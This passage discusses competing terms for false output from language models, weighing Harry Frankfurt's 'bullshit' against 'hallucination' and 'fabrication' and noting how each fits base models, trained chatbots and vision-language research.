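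Other critics prefer "bullshit", which the philosopher Harry Frankfurt used for speech whose speaker does not care whether it is true. The term suits a base model, which learns to predict text whether or not the text is true. It fits less well for a chatbot that developers have trained to decline unfamiliar questions, and "not caring" describes a model in human terms just as "hallucinating" does. The drawback of "fabrication" is that it already has a narrower meaning in research on vision-language models, as the counterpart of omission.
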